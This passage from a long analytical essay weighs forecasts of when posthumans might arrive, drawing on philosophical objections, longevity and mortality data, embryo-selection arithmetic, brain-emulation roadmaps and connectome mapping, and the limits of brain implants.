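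Fuller's argument about motive is stronger. He observes that transhumanists typically expect the posthuman era to arrive within their own natural lifetimes, in under fifty years and quite possibly within a generation. A date early enough to save the forecaster's life deserves extra scrutiny, though it could still be correct. Fuller mainly asks whether people would still believe in transhumanism if only the descendants of their non-transhumanist neighbours were going to benefit. He doesn't think cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, removes the problem, because reviving a person was as speculative in 2018 as it had been fifty years earlier.

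### Whether people would choose it

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010), which examines four of its advocates, including Kurzweil. According to the publisher's summary, the most dramatic ways of enhancing our minds "could in fact kill us", very long lives might lose experiences of great value, and posthumans might tyrannise over everyone else. Agar puts the burden of proof on the enthusiasts, who he says should show that the futures they like are very probable and not merely possible.

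Agar's main argument against Kurzweil treats uploading as a bet. If a computer can be conscious, an uploaded person gains speed, safety and room to grow. If it cannot, the person dies and leaves behind a program that talks like them. Kurzweil tends to compare uploading with ageing and death, but Agar points out that by the time anyone can upload a mind, medicine should also be able to offer a long, healthy and somewhat enhanced life to people who stay biological. Someone who refuses to upload therefore gives up much less than Kurzweil suggests, and avoids the risk of being killed by the procedure.

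Roughly, if staying biological offers 90 per cent of what a successful upload would, uploading is worthwhile only when the chance that it kills is below 10 per cent, and at 99 per cent the chance must be below 1 per cent. Better AI weakens Kurzweil's case in one respect, because the systems that perfect uploading would presumably also improve ordinary medicine, making it more attractive to stay biological. An upload that seemed successful would not show that the person had survived, since a program copied from a human brain would claim to be conscious whether or not it was.

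Agar's argument suggests that people might decline uploading once it existed, but it doesn't make the technology more distant. Bostrom allowed for this possibility by distinguishing between having a capability and using it. Some people would still take the bet, since a dying person whom medicine can't help has little to lose, and only a few such people would be needed to produce the first uploads. The argument therefore counts more heavily against a posthuman society than against a first posthuman.

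Pearce agrees with part of Agar's worry but draws the opposite conclusion. In 2026 he wrote that off-the-scale intelligence would transform people "out of all recognition", and that reassurances about keeping one's values and relationships are "just verbiage" for a conservative audience. He accepts this because he wants suffering to end more than he wants present people to survive. Many people would object to such a change, and their number will affect when most of humanity changes, if it ever does.

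### Forecasting something nobody can describe

The British philosopher David Roden, in *Posthuman Life* (2014), raises a difficulty for both early and late forecasts. He defines posthumans by their break with humanity rather than by superior abilities. Humans live inside a huge system of other people, tools, domesticated animals and institutions. A posthuman, for Roden, is a biological or artificial descendant of that system that can live independently outside it because of technical change. He argues that we cannot work out from current knowledge what such beings would think, feel or value, and that we could find out only by making some or becoming them.

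Bernal had reached a similar conclusion by 1929. After describing the mechanised body down to the shape of its case, he wrote that the psychology of its owner "must remain a mystery".

Roden's claim is a reason for modesty, but it doesn't favour a late date. Forecasters who extend a trend in lifespan or intelligence are predicting when improved humans will arrive. The beings he has in mind might come by some other route that no one is tracking, and they might come early. A fairly stupid machine that could maintain and reproduce itself without people would fit his definition better than a brilliant person with a brain implant who still lived and worked in human society. His definition and the FAQ's can therefore give different dates for the same sequence of events.

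For altered people, this difficulty affects timing more directly. Bernal expected people to take the physical steps without considering the psychological ones, and he thought the results might wreck the whole organism or enlarge its mind beyond prediction. A more careful society would want to watch the first volunteers for years before letting many others follow. AI could design the operation quickly and still be unable to predict what the patient would be like afterwards. If Roden is right, someone has to live through the change to find out, and testing a change meant to last a lifetime takes about a lifetime.

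## Evidence from ageing and genetics

Two of Bostrom's thresholds for a posthuman condition are a life expectancy of 500 years and cognitive ability two standard deviations above the current human maximum. Scientists already measure both traits, so demographers and geneticists can estimate how far people are from each threshold and how quickly they are approaching it.

### The death rate behind a 500-year life expectancy

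The demographer S. Jay Olshansky explains in *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, a webinar of the American Federation for Aging Research, that life expectancy is roughly how long a baby born today would live on average if death rates never changed. It is not a prediction of how long people will live. If the yearly risk of death at every age fell to 0.2 per cent, a country's life expectancy could pass 500 years before anyone there was older than 122.

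Americans aged 35 to 44 faced about that risk in 2019, so stopping everyone's ageing at about 40 would be enough. At a constant 0.2 per cent annual risk of death, about 82 per cent of people would reach 100, half would live past 346, and 14 per cent would reach 1,000.

Ageing prevents this because an adult's risk of death doubles roughly every seven years. Past 110, about half the survivors die each year, according to Italian figures in *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997*. The article's main thesis, that Calment, who holds the longevity record, was an impostor, is disputed, but the death rate doesn't depend on it. At that rate, only about one 110-year-old in 4,000 reaches 122, Calment's recorded age at death. Medicine would have to cut this group's death rate 250-fold to reach 0.2 per cent.

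### Escape velocity by 2032

To reach longevity escape velocity, medicine would have to add a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Death rates at every age would have to fall by about 10 per cent a year just to keep an ageing person's risk of death from rising.

American life tables show how much life expectancy medicine would have to restore each year to offset ageing. A man of 60 can expect another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04, according to 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Ageing by a year shortens his remaining life expectancy by nine months rather than twelve because he has survived the year. A woman of the same age loses ten months.

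Kurzweil now expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity by 2032, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026). Popular Mechanics had earlier reported his date as 2029, and 24 Канал still gave 2029 in November 2026. In the 24 Канал report, he says research already gives people back about four months for every year they live.

He is optimistic because of AI. He expects computers to scan millions of molecules, find drug targets and simulate biological processes, so that medical discovery speeds up as computing did (Gefen, 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*). He doesn't promise immortality, since people would still die from accidents, violence and infections.

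Life expectancy is rising more slowly than he describes. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024) reports that life expectancy at birth has been growing by less than 0.2 years annually in several countries, including the United States. The annual gain would have to increase fivefold in six years to reach a full year by 2032. It has mostly shrunk for decades.

Even if Kurzweil is right about 2032, a civilisation could reach escape velocity then and not meet Bostrom's 500-year threshold until long afterwards. Life expectancy in the longest-lived places is about 85 years. If it rose by one year per year from 2032, it would reach 500 in about 2447. To reach 500 by 2100, it would have to rise by about six years every year. Kurzweil expects the gains to keep growing after escape velocity, but that is a separate forecast from the 2032 date.

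Olshansky rejects the idea of escape velocity, and in November 2026 he compared it to voodoo. He also points out that nobody could confirm it quickly. If a treatment is supposed to add twenty years of life, researchers have to wait to see whether people live those years. They also have to count deaths from all causes, because a person saved from one disease may soon die of another. Even if medicine reached escape velocity in 2032, we might not know for decades.

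### What the death records show

Olshansky's main evidence is a study that he and three colleagues published in *Nature Aging* in October 2024. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. They wanted to know whether "radical life extension" was still happening, which they defined as life expectancy rising by about three years per decade, as it did in the twentieth century.

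Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in longevity slowed in almost all the places studied. South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions, probably because most of their gains came only in the previous 25 years. The slowdown was sharpest after 2010, according to the press release in Scimex's *Our lifespans aren't getting much longer*.

The researchers also calculated how many babies born recently would live to 100:

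| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten places | About 5% | 1.8% |
| Hong Kong, the highest | 12.8% | 4.4% |
| United States | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Estimated ceiling unless medicine markedly slows ageing | 15% | 5% |

In the late 1980s, when other demographers were asking how low death rates could go, Olshansky asked how low they would have to go to produce a given life expectancy. The 2024 study estimates that death rates would have to fall by 20.3 per cent to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, and by 9.5 per cent to raise men's from 82 to 83. Escape velocity would need reductions on roughly that scale every year. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the longevity advocacy group Lifespan.io, reports the study's estimate that a life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

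Each extra year of life expectancy is harder to gain because the people left to save are mostly old. In the AFAR webinar, the economist Andrew Scott compares life expectancy to a telescope with a segment for each stage of life. Most past gains came from extending the early segments. A child saved from an infection gains decades, but nearly all children in rich countries already survive, so further gains there have to come from people in their eighties and nineties, who are at risk from many diseases at once.

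Other demographers have reached similar results by different methods. *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*, from the La Follette School of Public Affairs, describes a study of 23 rich countries which found that no generation born after 1939 will live to 100 on average. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* estimates about an 89 per cent chance that somebody will reach 126 this century and about a 13 per cent chance that somebody will reach 130, with 135 extremely unlikely. These projections assume that old people will keep dying at about the present rates, so they do not account for a possible treatment for ageing.

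### Treatments that demographers cannot see

Longevity researchers dispute that assumption. De Grey told Lifespan.io that the 2024 study gives solid evidence that lifespans will rise by no more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. But its title calls radical life extension in this century implausible, and he says the study gives no basis for thinking that such breakthroughs are implausible.

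He is right that death records from 1990 to 2019 can't show what a treatment that slowed human ageing would do, because nobody had one then. Olshansky and his colleagues largely concede this, writing that their limits "are not brick walls for longevity", and Olshansky wants more research on slowing ageing. The two sides disagree about how likely a breakthrough is, which demographic data can't show.

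However, the data weaken Kurzweil's argument. Between 1990 and 2019, doctors became much better at treating heart disease and several cancers, yet life expectancy grew more and more slowly. Olshansky compares the problem to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster the longer a person lives. AI would run into the same difficulty if it only helped companies find more drugs of the same kind. To avoid this, it would have to help them slow or reverse ageing itself, and the speed at which computers screen molecules is a poor guide to when that will happen.

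Comparisons between species suggest that people could live much longer. The biologist Venki Ramakrishnan points out in *Will we ever achieve immortality?* (2026) that mice live about two years, while bowhead whales and Greenland sharks live for centuries, although all are built from the same chemical ingredients. He thinks ageing is a side effect of natural selection, which favours genes that help an animal grow and reproduce early, even if they harm it later. Ageing may therefore be hard to treat, because changing such a gene could disrupt its benefits early in life. Ramakrishnan doesn't expect people to live much beyond 120 unless scientists alter the biology of ageing.

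In 2000 Steven Austad, a biologist who studies ageing, bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Both agreed that this would require a breakthrough, probably by the middle of this century, and Austad still expects one. He is far less optimistic than Kurzweil, though, since nobody could settle the bet in his favour before the 2100s and 150 is well short of 500.

Partial reprogramming, the closest thing to a treatment that makes cells younger, entered human trials in 2026. In 2006, the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can return an adult cell to a state like that of an embryonic stem cell. The cell then loses its specialised function, which would be disastrous in a working organ. Partial reprogramming switches on some of these genes for a limited time, in the hope that the cell will recover youthful features but remain, for example, a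 nerve cell. In 2020, the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair and colleagues used three of the genes to regrow damaged optic nerves in mice and reverse some loss of vision.

Life Biosciences, a company that Sinclair co-founded, announced in June 2026 that it had treated its first patient, as Ledford reports in *World-first* (2026). The trial has these features:

- It will include up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and six with sudden damage to the optic nerve from poor blood supply.
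- Doctors inject a harmless virus carrying the three genes into one eye.
- The patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks to switch the genes on. They switch off again when the patient stops.

The company presented its first results in October, as Park describes in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026). Three glaucoma patients had received the lowest dose. None had a serious side effect by day 56, and two showed early signs of better vision, according to DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026). The improvement could easily be chance, since there were so few patients and scores on visual field tests vary from one session to the next. Nobody yet knows whether it will last after the genes are switched off.

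The trial matters more as a first test of safety. Reprogramming could turn some cells cancerous, and the eye is a good place to start partly because a mistake there is less likely to kill the patient. The company's chief scientific officer told Ledford that it is proceeding "one age-related disease at a time" and is not trying to rejuvenate the whole body. It took six years to get from the mouse experiment to a single human eye. Treating every major organ would take many more such steps, even if AI shortened each one, and researchers would then have to wait to see whether patients lived longer.

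### Choosing embryos

The threshold for cognition is also further away than it sounds. If intelligence follows a normal distribution, the cleverest of 8 billion people should be a little over 6 standard deviations above the average. The threshold is 2 standard deviations higher still, at about 8, which corresponds to an IQ of 220. No test can measure an IQ that high, so the figure only expresses distance from the average.

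The most studied way to raise intelligence genetically is embryo selection. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), have their DNA read, and implant the one with the highest polygenic score, a prediction of intelligence that adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, concluded that selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years, though large gains could build up over several generations.

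The gain from one round can be calculated roughly as

gain = 15 × *i* × √(*R*²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score captures. *R*² is halved because embryos of the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. The factor *i* is how many standard deviations above the average the best embryo is expected to be, which is 1.54 for ten embryos.

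The online analysis *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that common genetic variants explain at least 33 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores. Putting that into the formula gives a gain of about 9 points for the best of ten embryos, which is the upper bound that the analysis reports. If a genetic score captured half of all variation, the gain would be about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of a hundred embryos with that score would raise the gain to about 19 points, less than double the gain from ten.

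Real scores have done much worse. The geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the highest-scoring of ten embryos would be only about 2.5 IQ points above the average embryo. They also studied large families with adult children, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of them, even though height is easier to predict than intelligence. Predictors have improved since, but the gain grows with the square root of *R*², so doubling the variation a score captures raises the gain by only about 40 per cent.

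Scores for disease have similar problems. A study described in USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* compared choosing the best of ten embryos with choosing at random, and found that the reduction in disease risk was usually very small and highly uncertain. Companies still sell embryo selection, and at least one has offered it for cognitive ability.

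To reach the threshold, parents would have to repeat the process in each generation. The table assumes that the founding parents are average, that a generation takes 28 years and that each round works as well as the one before.

| Gain per generation | Generations to gain 120 points | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points, Carmi's 2019 estimate | 48 | About 1,340 |
| 9 points, if a score captures a third of the variation | 13 | About 370 |
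| 11.5 points, if it captures half | 10 to 11 | About 290 |
| 19 points, the same score with 100 embryos | 6 to 7 | About 180 |

If both founders of a family were very clever, at 45 points above the average, and their children inherited about half of that advantage, the family would start only about two generations ahead in the third row. Bostrom's threshold also requires a large fraction of people to pass it, so one exceptional family would not be enough. Most parents in the world would have to use IVF and select for the same trait for centuries. This evidence suggests a distant date for posthumans if they arise through embryo selection over successive human generations, even with excellent predictors.

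### Generations in the laboratory

Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for children to grow up and have children. Scientists could avoid the wait if they could make eggs and sperm from stem cells. They would create a set of embryos, choose the best, take stem cells from them and turn these into new eggs and sperm. They could then combine eggs and sperm from different lines to create another set of embryos and repeat the process, with nobody born until the final round. Shulman and Bostrom thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could greatly increase the effect of embryo selection.

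If each round took six months, ten or eleven rounds would take about five years, compared with nearly three centuries for ordinary generations. The resulting child would need perhaps another 25 years to grow up. Laboratories would therefore have to master the technique by about 2070 for the first such adult to exist by 2100, and a whole society of them would take longer.

The technique works in mice. In 2016, the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues turned skin cells from adult mice into eggs that produced fertile young. It is much harder with human cells, partly because human eggs take far longer to mature. In September 2025, a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov at Oregon Health & Science University reported a different method. They put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, made the resulting eggs discard about half their chromosomes, and fertilised 82 of them. Roughly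 9 per cent developed for about six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected at least another decade of research before any clinical trial. This method needs a donated egg for every egg it produces, so it would be a poor way to make the hundreds of embryos that repeated selection requires.

Editing embryos directly would avoid repeated selection, but scientists would have to change a great many genes because each common variant has a tiny effect on intelligence. If an average edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 120 points would take 600 edits. Present methods can make unintended changes or alter only some of an embryo's cells, and the danger grows with every edit. The geneticist Peter Visscher and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that editing many variants in human embryos may become feasible within three decades, but their calculations concerned disease.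 In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Several American start-ups announced plans to study heritable editing that year.

### Predicting people who have never existed

All these calculations assume that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range where scientists measured them. Geneticists estimate a variant's effect by comparing people who carry it with people who do not, nearly all of them within 3 standard deviations of the average. They have no data on people who carry almost every favourable variant at once. Some pairs of variants may do the same job, so that having both adds little benefit.

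The scores would also become less accurate as selection continued. Most of the variants in a score are markers that people tend to inherit together with the variants that cause a difference. Every new generation, including one created in a dish, shuffles the DNA and separates some markers from those causes. Part of a score's apparent accuracy also comes from upbringing, because parents provide both genes and a home. That part doesn't help in choosing between embryos that will grow up in the same family.

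Breeders have pushed traits in animals and plants far beyond their original range. At the University of Illinois, an experiment that began in 1896 raised the oil content of maize from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent over roughly a hundred generations. Modern broiler chickens weigh about four times as much as birds of the same age from a 1957 breed. The physicist Stephen Hsu has used results like these to argue that human intelligence could rise far above anything yet seen. These results are good evidence that selection can push a trait shaped by many genes past the highest value in today's population.

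But many of those chickens have weak legs and overburdened hearts, and selecting for intelligence could also have harmful side effects. Chicken breeders could see how each generation turned out, discard the failures and correct their methods. That would be impossible over ten generations in a dish, because nobody could test an embryo's intelligence or find out whether it would develop a mental illness at 20.

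Scientists could restore the check by raising some children after every third round and waiting until they were about 25. Over ten rounds, this would add about 75 years. If the technique worked in 2045, the first children from the final round would reach adulthood around 2150 instead of in the mid-2070s. AI might improve the predictors and speed up the laboratory work, but it could not make the children grow up faster.

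## Evidence from brain emulation and brain implants

Brain emulation and implants would both avoid the wait for children to grow up. A copy of an adult's brain would start with an adult's memories and skills, and surgeons can put implants into adults.

### What a working emulation would achieve

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, describe three main steps:

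1. *Scan.* Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice finely enough to show individual connections.
2. *Reconstruct.* Software aligns the images, traces every neuron through them and estimates how each one behaves.
3. *Simulate.* A computer runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

Successful brain emulation would meet several of Bostrom's thresholds for a posthuman condition almost at once. Engineers could copy an emulated person until the population passed a trillion, though copying alone would not meet the cognitive threshold. An emulation would have no ageing body, and back-ups would protect it from accidents, so life expectancy could exceed 500 years. Sensory input would be easy to control, because Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating surroundings convincing to every sense would take only a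 minuscule fraction of the computing needed to emulate the brain.

Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the first emulations to be generic rather than models of particular people, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. Engineers could copy a generic emulation many times, but this would not extend the life of anyone alive today.

### The 2008 roadmap

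Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics, and most of the workshop's participants expected the required level to be between the fourth and the sixth. For each level, the roadmap gives the year when $1 million should buy enough processing power to run a human brain in real time. The dates depend on whether one extends the price trend for supercomputers or the slower trend for ordinary computers.

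| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, with changing connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within parts of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the level of detail in the second row is sufficient. The supercomputer trend has already proved too optimistic. Frontier, the first publicly ranked supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ calculations per second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. On the slower trend, $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2023, which is roughly what happened. If that trend continues, $1 million will buy enough computing power for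 the second row in 2068, and $1 billion will buy it in about 2049.

All the dates for whole brain emulation assume that an emulation can leave out details of the brain below some level, just as the exact voltages in a chip do not matter to the program it runs. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible.

### Sandberg's probability model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned this approach into a spread of dates. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, which varied in four main ways:

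- how much computing power an emulation needs, with the average near the second row of the table;
- how much computing power a project can afford, given a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a curve for falling prices;
- when somebody can scan a whole brain, assuming that serious work starts within 30 years and then takes about another ten;
- when neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model, which has a much wider spread.

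In each scenario, emulation arrives once the hardware, the scan and the neuroscience are all ready. The median date is 2064, half the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 per cent come before 2040. These figures leave out the 20 per cent of scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough. Including those scenarios lowers the chance of emulation by 2080 from 75 to 60 per cent.

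Of the alternatives Sandberg tried, changing the hardware curve affected the result most. His main version uses an S-curve for computing power per dollar. Replacing it with a plain exponential moved the median date for emulation to 2115. The exponential gives a later date, even though it has no ceiling, because it follows the slow average of the whole historical record, whereas the S-curve can follow the faster progress of recent years before it flattens. An older set of price data gave a median of 2059, but emulation never succeeded in 51 per cent of those scenarios.

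In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson mainly objected that the model makes computing costs approach an absolute floor by about 2040. He had good reason to question such an early floor, but the 2115 result shows that removing it does not by itself support an earlier date. Prices would also have to fall faster than their long-run average.

Sandberg says his model largely combines his own guesses. Hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of his scenarios and neuroscience in 35 per cent. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors, which a large data centre could provide, although moving data between them would slow the model down. The date therefore now seems to depend more on neuroscience, where Sandberg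 thought there was probably no way to estimate progress.

If neuroscience is the last of the fields needed for brain emulation to mature, emulation could be far off and still arrive abruptly, with little warning. By then computing could be so cheap that the first project could run a huge number of copies at once.

### What researchers have mapped

In 1986 researchers mapped an animal's whole nervous system for the first time, that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Such a wiring diagram is called a connectome. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed one for the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections.

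The largest result of 2026 is a map of a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, maps more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved.

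Brain mapping is much further behind in mammals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. This piece is about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and researchers have checked only a small fraction of the neurons in it. A similar piece of human cortex, less than a millionth of a human brain, contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully checked 104.

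Google's Michał Januszewski and Viren Jain, who worked on the male fly brain map, expect a fully checked map of a young zebrafish's brain next. In *A connectomics milestone* (2026), they write that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach".

### Why a wiring diagram is not an emulation

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but leaves out much of what determines how they behave. Electron microscope images reveal little about which chemicals a connection uses, which receptors detect them or which ion channels a neuron has. These affect how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another. A working brain also changes its connections as it learns, and hormones and other chemicals alter the activity of whole regions.

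Researchers can estimate the missing values by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it behaves the same way. But nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. The best recordings of a young zebrafish cover about 80 per cent of its brain, but are too slow to catch single firings. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years and still have no complete emulation, partly because the worm twists so much as it crawls that software loses track of its neurons.

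Some neuroscientists think that the brain's wiring reveals a great deal about its function. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a simulation of part of the fly's visual system that accurately predicts which neurons respond to different sights. Another group's 2024 model of the whole fly brain used very simple neurons, yet it predicted which neurons become active when a fly tastes sugar. However, Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was inactive during the test, and that the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

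In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. They had to guess most of the connections from a brain scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed. It showed that computers can run a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, but not that anyone knows enough about the brain to emulate one.

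In March 2026, the chief executive of Eon Systems, a start-up that hopes eventually to upload people, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. The company had connected the 2024 brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model sent only simple commands, such as "turn left", and that the body simulation already included software for walking and grooming. A short list of rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video.

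Advocates of emulation rejected the claim too. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that an emulation must reproduce the brain's internal activity as well as its outward behaviour. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to survive as an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly in the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one.

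The new male map includes the nerve cord, which was missing from Eon's model. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reports that hobbyists had connected the map to video games within days, and one of them had an AI write all the code. Running a fly's connectome is now easy, but checking that it produces fly-like behavior through the same mechanisms as a real fly will probably take years of laboratory work.

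### Extrapolating from neuron counts

The simplest forecast extends the growth in the number of neurons mapped. That number rose from 302 in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, it would reach the human brain's 86 billion in 2107, after about 19 more doublings. If it doubled every two years instead, the date would be 2062.

Two points cannot show whether growth is exponential, because any number of curves pass through both of them. They also give no estimate of error. Choosing other milestones changes the answer enormously:

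| Basis for the doubling time | Years per doubling | Whole human brain mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Half a fly brain (25,000 neurons) in 2020 to a whole one in 2024 | 1.6 | 2055 |
| Assumed two-year doubling | 2 | 2062 |
| Worm in 1986 to fly in 2024 | 4.3 | 2107 |
| Female fly brain in 2024 to male brain and nerve cord in 2026 | 7.9 | About 2176 |

The top and bottom rows reflect which projects happened to finish in those years more than the speed of the field. Researchers map whole animals, so the record rises in jumps. The next large jump would be to the mouse, which has 70 million neurons.

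Neuron counts also understate the work, because mammalian neurons are larger and branch more widely than those of flies. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts its volume at 30 million times a fly brain's. That requires nearly 25 doublings instead of 19, which at 4.3 years each would end around 2130.

According to the same summary, the capacity to record living neurons has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, which is also a doubling about every 4.3 years. At best, researchers can now record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would take nearly 20 more doublings, or until about 2110. But this trend may well stop early, because light does not travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want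 researchers to learn in small animals how structure determines function, and then to infer the behaviour of larger brains from their structure. That would remove the need to record a whole human brain, but if it fails, a complete map in 2107 would still not be an emulation.

Schons is more optimistic than the neuron count would suggest. He expects a convincing emulation of a fly or young fish in three to eight years and, if that succeeds, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to between about 2070 and 2100. That range is wide, but nearly all of it falls within this century. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so past trends reflect a very small effort, and a rich government or company could probably progress faster.

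### Implants and the cloud-connected neocortex

Kurzweil expects people to start connecting their neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s. The human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons. The implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Even if each electrode picked up a different neuron, the implant would record about one neuron in 16 million.

Neuralink first implanted the device in a person in January 2024, and two years later it said 21 people had joined its trials. Most of its early patients were paralysed by spinal injuries or motor neurone disease. They imagine moving a hand, and software converts their neural activity into cursor movements. In the first patient, most of the threads slipped out of place within weeks, but engineers restored much of the performance by changing the software.

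Other groups have restored people's speech. In 2023, a team at Stanford decoded attempted speech from a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong when using a large vocabulary. The following year, a team at the University of California, Davis used 256 electrodes to reach 97.5 per cent accuracy in a man with the same illness. These results greatly help people who cannot speak, but the Stanford system was still much slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute.

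Implants also fall short of ordinary ability in cursor control. Neuralink measured its first patient's control at 8 bits per second, a record for an implant, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. These devices restore part of a lost ability, and nobody has yet used one to exceed the normal human range.

To go beyond that range, an implant would have to improve on eyes, ears and fingers. That would be hard to do for a healthy person, whose eyes each send the brain something like ten million bits per second. The Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, however much their senses take in. If the limit lies in the brain's own processing, a faster connection would not remove it. Kurzweil could reply that the cloud would do the extra thinking, as an additional layer of cortex. But the cloud would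 then have to exchange patterns with billions of neurons in a form they could use, and no one knows how to do that.

Current devices are especially poor at putting information into the brain. Cochlear implants, the most successful example, have restored useful hearing to more than a million people with up to about two dozen electrodes, but they stimulate the nerve in the ear, not the cortex. In 2021, Spanish researchers reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could recognise some letters. The closest result to enhancement comes from a 2018 American experiment on epilepsy patients. Doctors recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, while the patients remembered things correctly. Playing similar patterns back through the electrodes later improved the patients' recall by about 35 per cent. Epilepsy often damages memory, so this does not show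 that the method would help a healthy brain.

Forecasts based on electrode counts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. The first patient in the BrainGate trials received 96 electrodes in 2004, and implants reached 1,024 in 2024, which means the count doubled about every six years. At that rate, implants would have one electrode for each of the neocortex's 16 billion neurons around 2164. But in 2025 Neuralink published a plan for more than 25,000 electrodes per implant by 2028. If it met that target and sustained the same growth, it would reach 16 billion in 2045, the year Kurzweil expects the singularity. A four-year company plan is weak evidence for two decades of growth, and billions of wires would displace much of the brain, though a useful link might need far fewer electrodes.

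Kurzweil relies on nanobots that would communicate without wires, but nothing like them exists. In late 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced the smallest robots yet that can sense, compute and move by themselves. At about 200 by 300 micrometres, they are far too large for the brain's capillaries, which are less than 10 micrometres wide.

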